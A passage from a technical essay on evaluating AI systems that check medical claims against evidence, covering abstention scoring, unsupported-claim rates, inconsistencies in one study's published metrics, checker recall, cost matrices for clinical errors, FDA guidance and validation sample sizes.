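| Model | Right | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 18% | 4% |
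| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 5% | 2% |

GPT-5.2 is better than Claude if an error is penalized more than an abstention. Gemini has fewer errors and fewer missing answers than either, so it is the best choice whatever the penalties.

The study can't show whether the abstentions were justified, because every trial has a definite gold label. The annotators consulted the full article when the abstract was unclear, but the models saw only the title and abstract. In seven trials, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, while the full text showed that patients with localised disease could also join. The abstract didn't contain the correct answer in these trials, yet a model that answered "metastatic" was marked wrong and one that answered "unclear" lost coverage. To score abstention, annotators would need to give each trial a second label for whether the abstract alone is enough to decide.

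## Unsupported statements that reach the reader

An unsupported statement reaches the reader when the answer presents a claim as usable although the evidence does not support it. This failure is different from a wrong label, which doesn't always change what the reader sees. If the sources refute a claim and the judge labels it "insufficient", a system that withholds both refuted and insufficient claims gives the same answer as it would with the correct label.

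### What a wrong label does to an answer

The table takes claims about veltorin and pairs each with a wrong action:

| Claim and gold evidence state | Wrong action | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers blood pressure: supporting | partial | reads a needless caveat |
| Lowers blood pressure: supporting | abstain | misses a useful fact |
| Starting dose is 10 mg: partly supporting | full | does not learn that people with kidney disease start at 5 mg |
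| No interaction with ibuprofen: insufficient | full | gets reassurance that no source provides |
| Safe in pregnancy: conflicting | full | does not learn that a study found otherwise |
| Prevents strokes, after large trials have ruled this out: refuting | full | reads a false statement |

Each row counts as one error when calculating accuracy. The error in the first row makes the output slightly less clear to the reader, while any of the last four could lead to the wrong treatment. An evaluation therefore needs to count the system's unsupported statements separately.

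### UCCR, PAU and PAU precision

Shao defines three rates for this purpose. They depend on a set of usable claims, which the gold labels allow a system to state either plainly or with conditions. Critical claims are the main claims that the templates create for a question.

Unsupported Critical Claim Rate (UCCR) = stated critical claims outside the usable set / all stated critical claims

Partial Answer Utility (PAU) = usable claims stated / all usable claims

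PAU precision = usable claims stated / all claims stated

If a system states no critical claim, its UCCR is zero by definition. Reporting a disagreement doesn't count as stating the disputed claim.

In the original veltorin answer, two of the four claims are usable: the effect on blood pressure and the starting dose. If all four are critical, different policies score as follows:

| Claims stated | UCCR | PAU | PAU precision |
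|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| All four | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Blood pressure only | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Blood pressure, dose and pregnancy | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Blood pressure and dose | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Neither UCCR nor PAU is very informative alone, because a system can get a perfect UCCR by stating nothing and a perfect PAU by stating everything. PAU precision also covers non-critical claims, so it detects systems that pad their answers with minor unsupported details.

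The first problem occurs in Shao's results. On 20 synthetic questions, the complete system's UCCR and PAU were both zero, which Shao attributes to a mismatch between the labels and the system's format. In another test, raising one of the plain-threshold version's cut-offs by 0.05 lowered its PAU from 97.3% to 80.9%, but its UCCR stayed at zero.

None of the three rates can detect when a system drops a caveat. In the last row of the table, a system gets full credit for the dose claim even if it omits the exception for kidney disease, because the claim counts as usable with or without that exception.

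### Eight claims behind a rate of zero

Shao reports a UCCR of zero on the test set, where the complete system stated 306 critical claims. Even if the count of zero is right, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%, the upper end of Shao's 95% interval.

The other published scores are inconsistent with a count of zero. When all the stated claims are critical, UCCR and PAU precision must add up to 1. The published PAU precision is 0.9739, or 298 of 306, so eight stated claims were outside the usable set. Shao also reports a "risk" of 0.0261, or 8 of 306, defined as the share of stated critical claims that the gold labels do not support. This is equivalent to the printed definition of UCCR. The printed formula therefore gives a UCCR of 2.6%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 5.1%.

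The same calculation works for other versions of the system. The counts in the last two rows come from the published PAU and F1 and cover the 78 test items with new sources and evidence.

| System | Claims stated | Outside the usable set | UCCR by the printed formula | Published UCCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 319 | 20 | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| Relation scores, no selection | 319 | 20 | 6.3% | 20.7% |
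| Plain thresholds | 306 | 15 | 4.9% | 0% |
| Complete system | 306 | 8 | 2.6% | 0% |
| Complete system, 78 new items | 75 | 6 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Same items, shuffled evidence | 76 | 9 | 11.8% | 0% |

The first two systems state the same 319 claims, so the printed formula must give them the same rate. The published rates differ by 12 points, so Shao's code computes something other than the printed formula.

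The code may count a claim as unsupported only when the system's own record shows too little support for it. Shao describes UCCR as a measure within "the certificate definition", and the certificate is the record of each claim's status, passages and scores. Any system that drops claims below a support threshold would then score zero automatically, even with passages from the wrong questions. This would explain the last row, but only the code could confirm it.

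The eight claims also imply that the system's recall on conflicts is at most 60%. The usable set has 299 claims, the same as the number of test items with the gold action "full" (187) or "partial" (112), so the 20 claims outside it must belong to the 20 conflict items. The system stated eight of these 20 claims as usable, so it can have chosen "conflict" for at most 12 of them. Its action accuracy is still 90% because conflicts are so rare.

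At least three of the eight come from PubMedQA, since the system made only three errors on the new items from other sources. "Conflict" in PubMedQA means that the answer to the study's question was "no". If the templates turn each question into a positive statement, the system presented claims that their only source contradicts.

Some of the other stated claims may be harmless. In the pharmacist review, five of the seven "conflict" labels became full or conditional support, so the true rate of unsupported statements could be below 2.6%. An expert would need to read the eight claims to produce a convincing estimate.

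The system withheld only one usable claim, which concerned pregnancy, so up to 23 of its 32 action errors were swaps between "full" and "partial". Where the system gave "full" instead of "partial", the claim lost a caveat, and none of the three rates includes these errors.

### One claim per question

Shao designed the system for answers in which some claims have support and others don't, but the test set barely contains any. The published coverage of critical claims is 0.9592, or 306 of 319 claims. The test set also has 319 questions, so each has about one critical claim. A "partial" answer in this test is therefore usually one claim with a caveat, rather than an answer that keeps some claims and drops others.

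Longer answers give errors more chances to occur. If each stated claim has a probability u of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one is

1 − (1 − u)<sup>n</sup>.

If u is 2.6%, 10% of four-claim answers and 23% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. Even at 1.2%, about 12% of ten-claim answers would contain one. Real errors probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower these figures. An evaluation should report both the rate per claim and the share of answers with at least one unsupported statement.

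### How many errors a checker finds

Unlike the claims in Shao's test, the statements in a chatbot's free-form answer have no gold labels, so developers often use an automatic checker to count the unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues tested how well such checkers find errors that clinicians marked in the MedExpert dataset.

MedExpert has 108 clinician-written questions about prenatal care and the mental health of young adults (*Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, 2026). Five language models answered each question, giving 540 answers. Some of the models are old, such as Llama-2 7B, so the number of errors is weak evidence about current chatbots. Huang and colleagues split the answers into 27,751 claims and had GPT-5.4, a more recent model, judge them.

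The clinicians marked text only as false or not, so the team merged the judge's four labels into two classes. A sentence counts as flagged if any of its claims has a label on the error side. Clinicians had marked errors in 224 of the 10,174 sentences. The table gives the published recall and F1, together with approximate figures that follow from them:

| Labels counted as errors | Recall | F1 | Precision | Sentences flagged | Error rate among the rest |
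|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | – | 0 | 2.2% |
| Refuted | 17.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 700 | 2.0% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 33.9% | 5.9% | 3.2% | 2,400 | 1.9% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 45.1% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 3,300 | 1.8% |

The last row describes a cautious policy that shows a sentence only if the judge labels all its claims "supported". This policy would withhold a third of the text and still show more than half of the marked errors. The error rate in the text shown would fall only from 2.2% to 1.8%.

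Using the widest merged class instead of the first finds 63 more errors but flags about 2,600 more sentences, of which about 2.4% contain a marked error. Choosing at random from the sentences not yet flagged would give 2.0%, so the labels "no evidence" and "ambiguous" carry almost no information about errors in this dataset.

### What merging does on other test sets

On SciFact, counting all three labels instead of only "refuted" raised the same checker's recall from 81.4% to 97.0% but lowered its precision from 57.3% to 35.5%. Many SciFact claims have the gold label "not enough information", which the binary score doesn't treat as an error. Every such claim that the judge correctly labels "no evidence" therefore becomes a false alarm when the labels are merged.

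CovidFact, a set of COVID-19 claims from the web, shows the opposite effect. It has no such label, and 68% of its claims are false. Merging all three labels cut precision from 94.8% to 80.3% but raised recall from 33.7% to 76.3%, so F1 rose from 49.7% to 78.2%. The best way to merge the labels therefore depends on how often a claim without evidence is false. It also depends on what the system does with the result. A system can merge "no evidence" with "refuted" if it withholds unproven claims, but not if it tells readers that a claim is wrong.

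The low F1 on MedExpert makes the checker look weaker than it is, because errors there are rare. When only "refuted" counted as a flag, the checker wrongly flagged about 6.5% of the sentences without marked errors, compared with about 16.5% of the corresponding claims in SciFact. If errors were as common in MedExpert as in SciFact (21%), the checker's precision would be about 42% instead of 5.6%. The rarity of errors does not explain the low recall.

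### Errors in the clinicians' labels

Recall is only meaningful if the marked errors are real. Five clinicians rechecked the 225 sentences that MedExpert's annotators had marked and kept 86 as factual errors. Of the other 139, they judged that 63 contained no error and 37 involved an omission, and they treated the original notes on the remaining 39 as general comments.

When only a "refuted" verdict counted as detecting an error, the checker's recall on the 86 confirmed errors was 25.6% (95% interval 17.5% to 35.7%). Even at the upper limit, it would miss most errors. The true figure may be lower, because the clinicians saw the verdicts and reasoning of six automatic checkers during the review, which could have made them more likely to agree with the checkers.

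In 38 of the 86 sentences, the checker labelled every claim "supported". It flagged the other 48 under the widest merged class, but for ten of these its reason did not match the clinicians', so it found the right error in only 44% of the 86 sentences.

Annotators also miss errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, experts reviewed 124 sections of MedExpert answers on which a model judge and the original labels disagreed. The study concludes that annotation by one person in a single pass may undercount factual errors. Some of the checker's apparent false alarms on MedExpert may therefore be real errors, and its true precision may be higher than 5.6%.

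### Why the same checker does better on SciFact

Huang and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. The evidence may not be in the store, the search may fail to find it, or it may not match the claim closely enough for the judge to use. They measured the first by checking how many of each dataset's evidence titles appear in their store:

| Test set | Evidence titles in the store | Recall, "refuted" only | Recall, all three labels |
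|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90% | 81.4% | 97.0% |
| SciFact-Open | 81% | 78.7% | 98.9% |
| HealthVer | 42% | 37.5% | 74.6% |
| CovidFact | 14% | 33.7% | 76.3% |
| MedExpert | unknown | 17.0% | 45.1% |

Datasets with lower coverage also had lower recall for refuted claims, although they differ in many other ways. Missing documents can't be the whole explanation, because recall on the rechecked sentences was lower with wider web searches (15.1% to 17.4%) than with the original store (25.6%).

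The second problem gets worse as the store grows. SciFact's own collection has about 5,000 abstracts, chosen based on its claims, but the checker had to find the same evidence among 30.3 million passages.

The third problem, combining evidence from several passages, remains even after a good search. To verify that elderly patients need a lower dose of a drug, a judge may have to combine one passage that links age to weaker liver function with another that links weaker liver function to the dose. Neither passage is enough to verify the claim alone. More computation did not solve this. GPT-5.4 used eight times as many reasoning tokens (units of text) at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, but recall was 25.6% at both settings.

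### A low error rate does not prove that the checker works

The cardiology pipeline of Masimov and colleagues has an estimated error rate of 3.2% among the claims it accepts. The estimated rate is 2.0% among MedExpert sentences that pass the check for refuted claims, even though that check misses five errors in six. The rate after checking can be low because the checker is good or because the original answers contained few errors. Distinguishing the two requires the error rate both before and after the check.

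Even with a low error rate, Masimov and colleagues project that about 452 of the 14,274 claims their pipeline accepted are wrong, with an interval of 95 to 963. The physician found five errors, all of them small departures from the guideline rather than inventions. One answer raised a recommendation from class IIa to class I, which changes "should be considered" to "is recommended". A reader would have trouble spotting such a change, and a doctor could act on it.

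Masimov and colleagues suggest that a second judge could catch most of the remaining errors, since it had refuted three of the five and called a fourth unverifiable. But the review over-represented disputed claims. Out of 300 accepted claims, the physician checked all 11 that the second judge had disputed and only 89 of the other 289. After weighting for this, refutations alone would catch about a third of the errors. Also counting claims the judge called unverifiable raises the estimate to two thirds, but that increase depends on a single claim.

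### The count depends on who does the counting

Different checkers can give very different rates of unsupported citations for the same text. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied five checkers to answers that AI systems had written from scientific papers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to about 18% with the strictest.

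Three of the checkers also judged the same 300 cited sentences. Their agreement on which citations had support was 0.90 to 0.96, but their agreement on which to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30. When one checker flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. Checkers can therefore have high overall agreement while disagreeing about most of the citations they flag.

Each checker's results could be corrected if its error rate were known, but an error rate measured on one dataset doesn't apply to another. On SciFact, the strictest checker rejected 75% of the claims that had support. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 75% of the citations in the AI systems' answers, but it flagged 18%.

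Goo and colleagues propose using human labels to set the checker's threshold. Suppose a hospital has 199 citations that experts have judged unsupported, and the checker gives each a support score from 0 to 1. To catch at least 90% of new unsupported citations on average, the hospital sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the 180th as the threshold, since (199 + 1) × 0.9 = 180. The system then flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold.

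This method also uses conformal prediction, so the guarantee again holds only if new unsupported citations resemble the 199. A threshold set with unrelated passages from the same paper caught 90% of similar cases but only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passages are more closely related to the claims. A medical search also returns passages on the right topic, so a hospital would need labelled examples from its own searches. Setting the threshold on harder cases restores the guarantee but sends more correct citations to human reviewers.

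### Passages that distract and evidence from memory

Retrieval can also create errors. Deka and Singh compared the verdicts of three trained classifiers with and without passages from PubMed. The passages turned about 28% of all verdicts from right to wrong, and only 14% to 16% from wrong to right. The effect depended heavily on the source of the claim:

| Source of the claim | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
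|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 6.1% | 29.4% |
| SciFact | 10.9% | 20.9% |
| HealthVer | 27.7% | 15.9% |
| HealthFC | 39.3% | 21.5% |
| PUBHEALTH | 31.0% | 11.3% |

Passages from PubMed improved verdicts on claims about research findings but worsened them on broader claims about public health. Some of the correct verdicts that were lost had probably been lucky guesses based on the claim's wording. On HealthFC, the same passages raised the average macro-F1 of general language models from 0.335 to 0.471, so a passage that misleads one kind of model may help another.

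Only some of these changes would put an unsupported statement in front of a reader. Without passages, Qwen3.6-27B correctly found no answer to a claim about high blood pressure, weak immunity and COVID-19 risk, but with passages it labeled the claim supported. For a claim that blamed a train crash on a "Deep State" plot, the passages changed a correct "contradicted" label to "unaddressed". A system that withholds contradicted and unaddressed claims would print the first claim and still withhold the second. Deka and Singh don't report how many changes were of each kind.

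A correct verdict can also come with unsupported evidence. Many of the models in the study had to write a short evidence passage with each verdict. The fine-tuned models were trained on claims paired with reference evidence and tested on claims alone. They had learned to write in the style of a research summary but had no source to summarise during testing, so every study detail in those passages came from memory.

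Deka and Singh list plausible but unsupported details among the failures, but do not report how often these occurred. Two students rated 100 of the study's outputs and agreed on the support rating for 56. They rated only 11 of those 56 as fully or partially supported by the reference evidence. The sample favoured difficult cases, so this share should not be used to estimate how often outputs are supported in ordinary use.

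Automatic scores don't answer the question either. Four models judged whether the written evidence followed from the reference evidence, and their average scores ranged from 7.6% to 67.2%. Written evidence can also be true without following from the one reference the dataset provides. To count added details, an evaluator would have to split the written evidence into claims and check each against the sources, as with the answer itself.

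## What errors cost in clinical and regulatory use

A rate of unsupported statements gives every statement equal weight, whether it concerns the colour of veltorin tablets or the drug's safety in pregnancy. To compare systems for a particular use, an evaluator has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is for that use, including missing caveats and needless abstentions.

### From a confusion matrix to expected harm

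A cost matrix has one entry for each combination of the system's action and the gold action. The entries below are invented. One unit is the harm from withholding one usable claim, so an entry of 20 means a harm as bad as 20 such abstentions.

| System's action | Gold: full | Gold: partial | Gold: conflict | Gold: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Partial | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
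| Conflict | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Abstain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is 0.5 for adding a needless caveat and 2 for omitting a needed one. Presenting a disputed claim as settled has a penalty of 20, or 8 if the system adds a condition. Falsely reporting conflict over a fully supported claim has a penalty of 3, because it could lead someone to stop a useful drug.

If n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of claims with system action i and gold action j, c<sub>ij</sub> is the matching cost and N is the total number of claims, then

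expected cost per claim = sum of (n<sub>ij</sub> × c<sub>ij</sub>) / N.

Systems A and B from the section on accuracy each made 32 errors on 319 items. System A swapped "full" and "partial" 16 times in each direction. System B did so six times in each direction and labelled all 20 conflicts "full". The matrix gives these costs:

| System | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
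| System A | 90.0% | 40 | 13 |
| System B | 90.0% | 415 | 130 |
| Always "full" | 58.6% | 624 | 196 |
| Always "partial" | 35.1% | 253.5 | 79 |
| Always "abstain" | 0% | 319 | 100 |

Systems A and B have the same accuracy, but B's total cost is ten times A's and higher than the cost of withholding every answer. If B labelled the 20 conflicts "partial" instead of "full", its total cost would fall from 415 to 175, although its macro-F1 would drop slightly.

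### Choosing an action for one claim

A system can use the same matrix to choose an action. Suppose experts reviewed 200 claims that a system had labelled "full" and found that 140 deserved "full", 50 "partial" and 10 "conflict". For the next such claim, the estimated probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The expected costs are

full: 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5

partial: 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.75

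conflict: 0.70 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.6

abstain: 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.0.

"Full" is by far the most likely label, but "partial" has half the expected loss. Two thirds of the expected loss for "full" comes from the 5% chance of a conflict. Choosing the label with the lowest expected loss extends the earlier rule for answering or abstaining to four actions.

This result depends on the partial answer stating the right condition. A stock phrase such as "ask your doctor" would not tell a reader with kidney disease to start at 5 mg. If a vague caveat removed only half the cost of omitting the caveat, a correct "partial" would have a cost of 1 instead of 0, and the expected cost of "partial" would rise to 1.0, the same as abstaining.

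### Who should set the costs

The people who know the consequences of errors should decide how much weight each type of error gets. For a hospital service, these are its clinicians, pharmacists and patients. A developer should not decide alone, since a product that answers more questions is easier to sell. The group should agree on the weights before anyone sees the test results. Concrete trade-offs are easier to judge than abstract scores. For example, an evaluator could ask how many usable answers the service should give up to prevent one false assurance about pregnancy.

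The answers will vary, so the evaluator should test whether the decision survives a range of values. The table changes one cost at a time in the example above:

| Cost | Value used | "Partial" remains cheapest if the cost is |
|---|---|---|
| Needless caveat | 0.5 | below 0.86 |
| Missing caveat | 2 | any value |
| Disputed claim, stated with a condition | 8 | below 13 |
| Disputed claim, stated plainly | 20 | above 5 |
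| False conflict on a fully supported claim | 3 | above 0.36 |
| Any abstention | 1 | above 0.75 |

The group can therefore disagree widely about the harm of stating a disputed claim plainly, and the choice of action will stay the same. It needs to examine the harm of needless caveats much more closely, because abstaining would become the better choice if that harm were slightly greater.

The probabilities need the same test. If the chance of a conflict rises above about 8% and the ratio of "full" to "partial" stays the same, abstaining has the lowest expected loss. If 10 of 200 reviewed claims have conflicts, the 95% interval for the conflict rate is 2.7% to 9.0%. That range includes 8%, so 200 claims are too few to determine whether to give a partial answer or abstain.

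### The same confusion in different hands

One cost matrix can't serve every user, because the costliest confusion and the effect of abstaining both depend on who reads the answer:

| User | Costliest confusion | What abstention leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician at the point of care | partly supporting read as supporting, such as a dose without its exception | a search of the drug label or a call to a pharmacist; in an emergency, a decision without the information |
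| Patient | conflicting or insufficient read as supporting, such as a false assurance about pregnancy | a question to a pharmacist, a search on a less reliable site, or stopping a needed drug |
| Systematic reviewer | insufficient read as supporting, so that a flawed trial looks sound | a person reads the trial report |
| Drug-safety team | a real sign of harm read as refuted or insufficient | a person reviews the report, or the sign of harm goes unnoticed if nobody does |
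| Reviewer of drug labels or promotional claims | partly supporting read as supporting, so that a claim covers too many patients or omits a risk | a delay while a specialist checks the claim |

Abstaining does the least harm in systematic reviews, where the reviewer would have read the report anyway, but it can be the most dangerous action in drug safety. If abstaining when the evidence conflicts with a claim carried a loss of 20 instead of 1, the expected loss from abstaining in the earlier example would rise from 1.0 to 1.95. A safety team should therefore have a person review every claim on which the system abstains.

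The harm from an error also depends on how far clinicians trust the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Clinicians may follow wrong advice, or they may fail to act because the software did not prompt them. An evaluation that scores only the statements the software produces misses the second kind of error.

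### Correct judgements without support

Systematic reviewers need judgements and a reason for each one. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (September 2026), Liang, Sheffield and colleagues from the US National Library of Medicine and the NIH Library tested whether language models can provide both.

The models assessed 97 randomised trials for risk of bias, the risk that flaws in a trial's design or reporting distorted its results. All the trials came from one Cochrane review of programmes to prevent mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries. The review's experts had already assessed them with RoB 2, a standard tool with detailed questions in five areas and an overall judgement.

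GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions from the trial reports and explained each answer. A search program then used each question, answer and explanation to find five passages in the report. GPT-5 judged whether those passages supported the answer, contradicted it or did neither, and had to copy a quotation.

The table shows the results for GPT-5. The second column merges the ordered answers into two groups, and the third requires the experts' exact answer. The last column is the accuracy minus the published gap between accuracy and support.

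| Area | Correct after merging | Exact match | Supported by the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 98% | 64% | 81% |
| Departures from the planned treatment | 94% | 54% | 60% |
| Missing outcome data | 81% | 71% | 57% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 80% | 42% | 67% |
| Selective reporting | 95% | 45% | 62% |
| Overall judgement | 100% | 91% | 63% |

GPT-5 put every overall judgement in the right group, but 37% of them had no support in the retrieved passages. In the other areas, the share of answers that were correct but unsupported is at least the difference between the second and last columns. For departures from the planned treatment, that share was at least 34%.

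Average support was 64.3% for GPT-5 and between 60% and 65% across the three models. In the abstract, Liang and colleagues report 90% to 98% accuracy after merging, but their detailed results for missing data and outcome measurement are 78% to 83%. GPT-5's agreement with the experts on outcome measurement was also weak, with a weighted kappa of 0.29.

The third of answers without support were not necessarily invented. Support rose steadily as the judge received one, three and then five passages, so a longer search might find support for more answers. Some correct answers are also hard to support with a quotation. For example, if a trial report never describes how the investigators concealed the treatment assignments, "no information" is the right answer, but no passage states it.

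GPT-5 also graded its own assessments. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge instead, it placed far more answers outside the scope of the evidence. The absolute rates are therefore less certain than the finding that accuracy and support can differ widely. In another test, GPT-5's support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and its accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7% when it used minimal reasoning, which suggests that careful reasoning helps.

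A review team could use such a checker to decide which answers a person should examine first. Checking took 50 to 158 seconds per trial, and about a third of the answers would go to a reviewer. Liang and colleagues advise against using the checker without expert oversight. Reviewers would also need to check some of the supported answers, because a quotation can support an answer that differs from the experts' judgement.

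### What the FDA asks of drug companies

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to match the amount of testing to the consequences of errors. It is for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it covers systems that evaluate reports of side effects. It does not cover drug discovery, or the use of AI to draft a submission if that has no effect on patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

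A company first defines the question and the model's context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering that question. It then determines the model risk from model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm that a wrong decision could cause.

In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high. In another, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume could cause a medication error, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and makes the risk medium.

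The same reasoning applies to a claim checker. Suppose a company uses one to check whether case reports link veltorin to liver damage. If a safety officer reads only the reports the checker selects, its influence is high. If the officer reads every report and uses the checker only to suggest a reading order, its influence is low. Missing a real danger would do the same harm in both cases, but in the second the officer has a chance to catch the checker's error.

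The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the development data, for example from a different trial or health system. If people work with the model, it recommends that the company test the people and the model together. The performance measures may include recall, precision, F1 and counts from a confusion matrix, all with confidence intervals. Shao's test set, which reuses much of the training evidence, would need a justification under these recommendations.

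The FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria for riskier models but gives no numbers. If the evidence for a particular use of a model is too weak, the company can reduce the model's influence, add safeguards, test the model further, change it or give up that use.

In June 2026, the FDA still marked the draft "Not for implementation", and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as awaiting finalisation. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and companies could take another approach that satisfies the law. In January 2026, the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency released ten guiding principles for AI in drug development.

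The timetable is uncertain. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had all left by July. The agency also uses its own language model, Elsa, to help staff write and summarise reports, so unsupported statements could affect its internal work too. On its website, the FDA (2026) still called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority in November.

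### When a claim checker counts as a medical device

The clinical decision support guidance is further along. The FDA lists it as final, and the current version dates from 29 January 2026. It explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
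2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, studies or guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition matters most for a system that checks claims. The FDA recommends that developers identify their sources, including the date or version of a guideline. Masimov and colleagues found that a claim can look wrong only because it follows a different version of the guideline. The FDA also recommends showing what is unknown about the patient, such as missing input data.

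A clinician can't review the basis for a claim if the attached quotation covers only part of that claim, so the strict rate of full support is more useful here than the lenient one. Silent abstention is also unsuitable, because the clinician can't tell whether the sources were missing or in conflict. When no source addresses the question, a short note saying so would be more helpful.

Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device, though the FDA does not enforce the device rules for some kinds of software. The same checker could therefore count as a device in a patient's app but not in a hospital.

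The rules for chatbots may change. The FDA has asked for comments on regulating generative AI devices based on their competencies, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

Neither the draft for drug companies nor the decision support guidance sets a minimum accuracy, a maximum rate of unsupported statements or a threshold for abstention. A developer therefore cannot cite either document as an FDA accuracy standard for checking claims.

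### Evidence for promotional claims

US rules for prescription drug advertising set a standard for the evidence behind a claim, whether a person or an automated system checks it. Under 21 CFR 202.1, an advertisement is misleading if it suggests that a drug is safer, more effective or useful in more patients than "substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience" has shown, unless the approved label permits the claim. Substantial evidence generally means adequate and well-controlled studies.

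A general-purpose checker may label a claim "supporting" because one abstract agrees with it, even if the study was small or had no control group. A company that uses such a checker on promotional claims needs a stricter definition of support and a separate check on the type of study.

Overstatement also matters more here than in most other uses. The regulation targets claims that are worded too strongly or cover too wide a group of patients, so a reviewer should count these separately from claims that only add a detail missing from the quotation. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the FDA plans new rules on drug advertising, which could change the standard.

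### A validation plan

Shao writes that validating the system for deployment would require independently sampled data from unseen sources, expert decisions on the labels and naturally occurring cases for abstention. A hospital could meet these requirements in six steps:

1. Define the use, the cost matrix and the pass mark before collecting any data.
2. Take real questions in the order they arrive and run the normal search on each. Some searches will return relevant passages that don't settle the claim, which provides naturally insufficient evidence.
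3. Exclude every drug label and article that the developers used, along with other versions of the same label and other papers on the same trial. Keep the usual mix of question types.
4. Have two experts label each claim without seeing the system's output, and ask a third to settle disagreements. They should record the evidence state, the right action and the reason for any "partial" label.
5. Check how many conflicts the sample contains and add more if necessary.
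6. Let clinicians answer some questions with the system and comparable ones without it, then count both the wrong advice they follow and the warnings they miss.

The fifth step needs a target number of conflicts. If the system's recall on conflicts is about 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1², or 62 conflicts. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 63 if conflicts were as common as in Shao's test set (6.3%). However, the pharmacist who reviewed Shao's labels kept only two of seven conflicts. If expert review confirmed the same share here, the sample would contain about 18.

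The hospital could find more conflicts by running several different checkers on a larger pool of claims and reviewing every claim that any of them flags. Using only the system under test would hide the conflicts it misses. The hospital would also need to review a random sample of the unflagged claims and weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of the pool. Without this weighting, the added conflicts would distort the overall error rate.

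The last number to settle is how many stated claims the experts must review. Suppose the hospital wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are unsupported. If it allows no errors, it needs the smallest n for which

(1 − 0.01)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05,

which is 299. This is a harsh test, because even a good system will usually make a mistake somewhere in 299 claims. If the hospital allows up to k errors, it needs the smallest n for which a system with an error rate of 1% would make k or fewer errors at most 5% of the time:

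| Errors allowed | Claims needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 67% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 95% |

Shao's 306 stated claims would just pass the test if they contained no errors, but would fail with the eight errors that the printed formula implies. For a system with an expected error rate of about 0.25%, a reasonable plan is to review 773 stated claims and allow three errors. If the system states 80% of claims, the hospital needs a total of about 970 claims to get 773 stated ones, which is close to the 1,000 in the random sample.

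The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If several claims come from the same answer, the hospital should multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With four claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the 773 claims become about 1,240. At five minutes per claim, two experts would need about 207 hours in total. Reviewing one randomly chosen claim from each answer avoids the adjustment and reduces the work to about 129 hours, but requires more questions.
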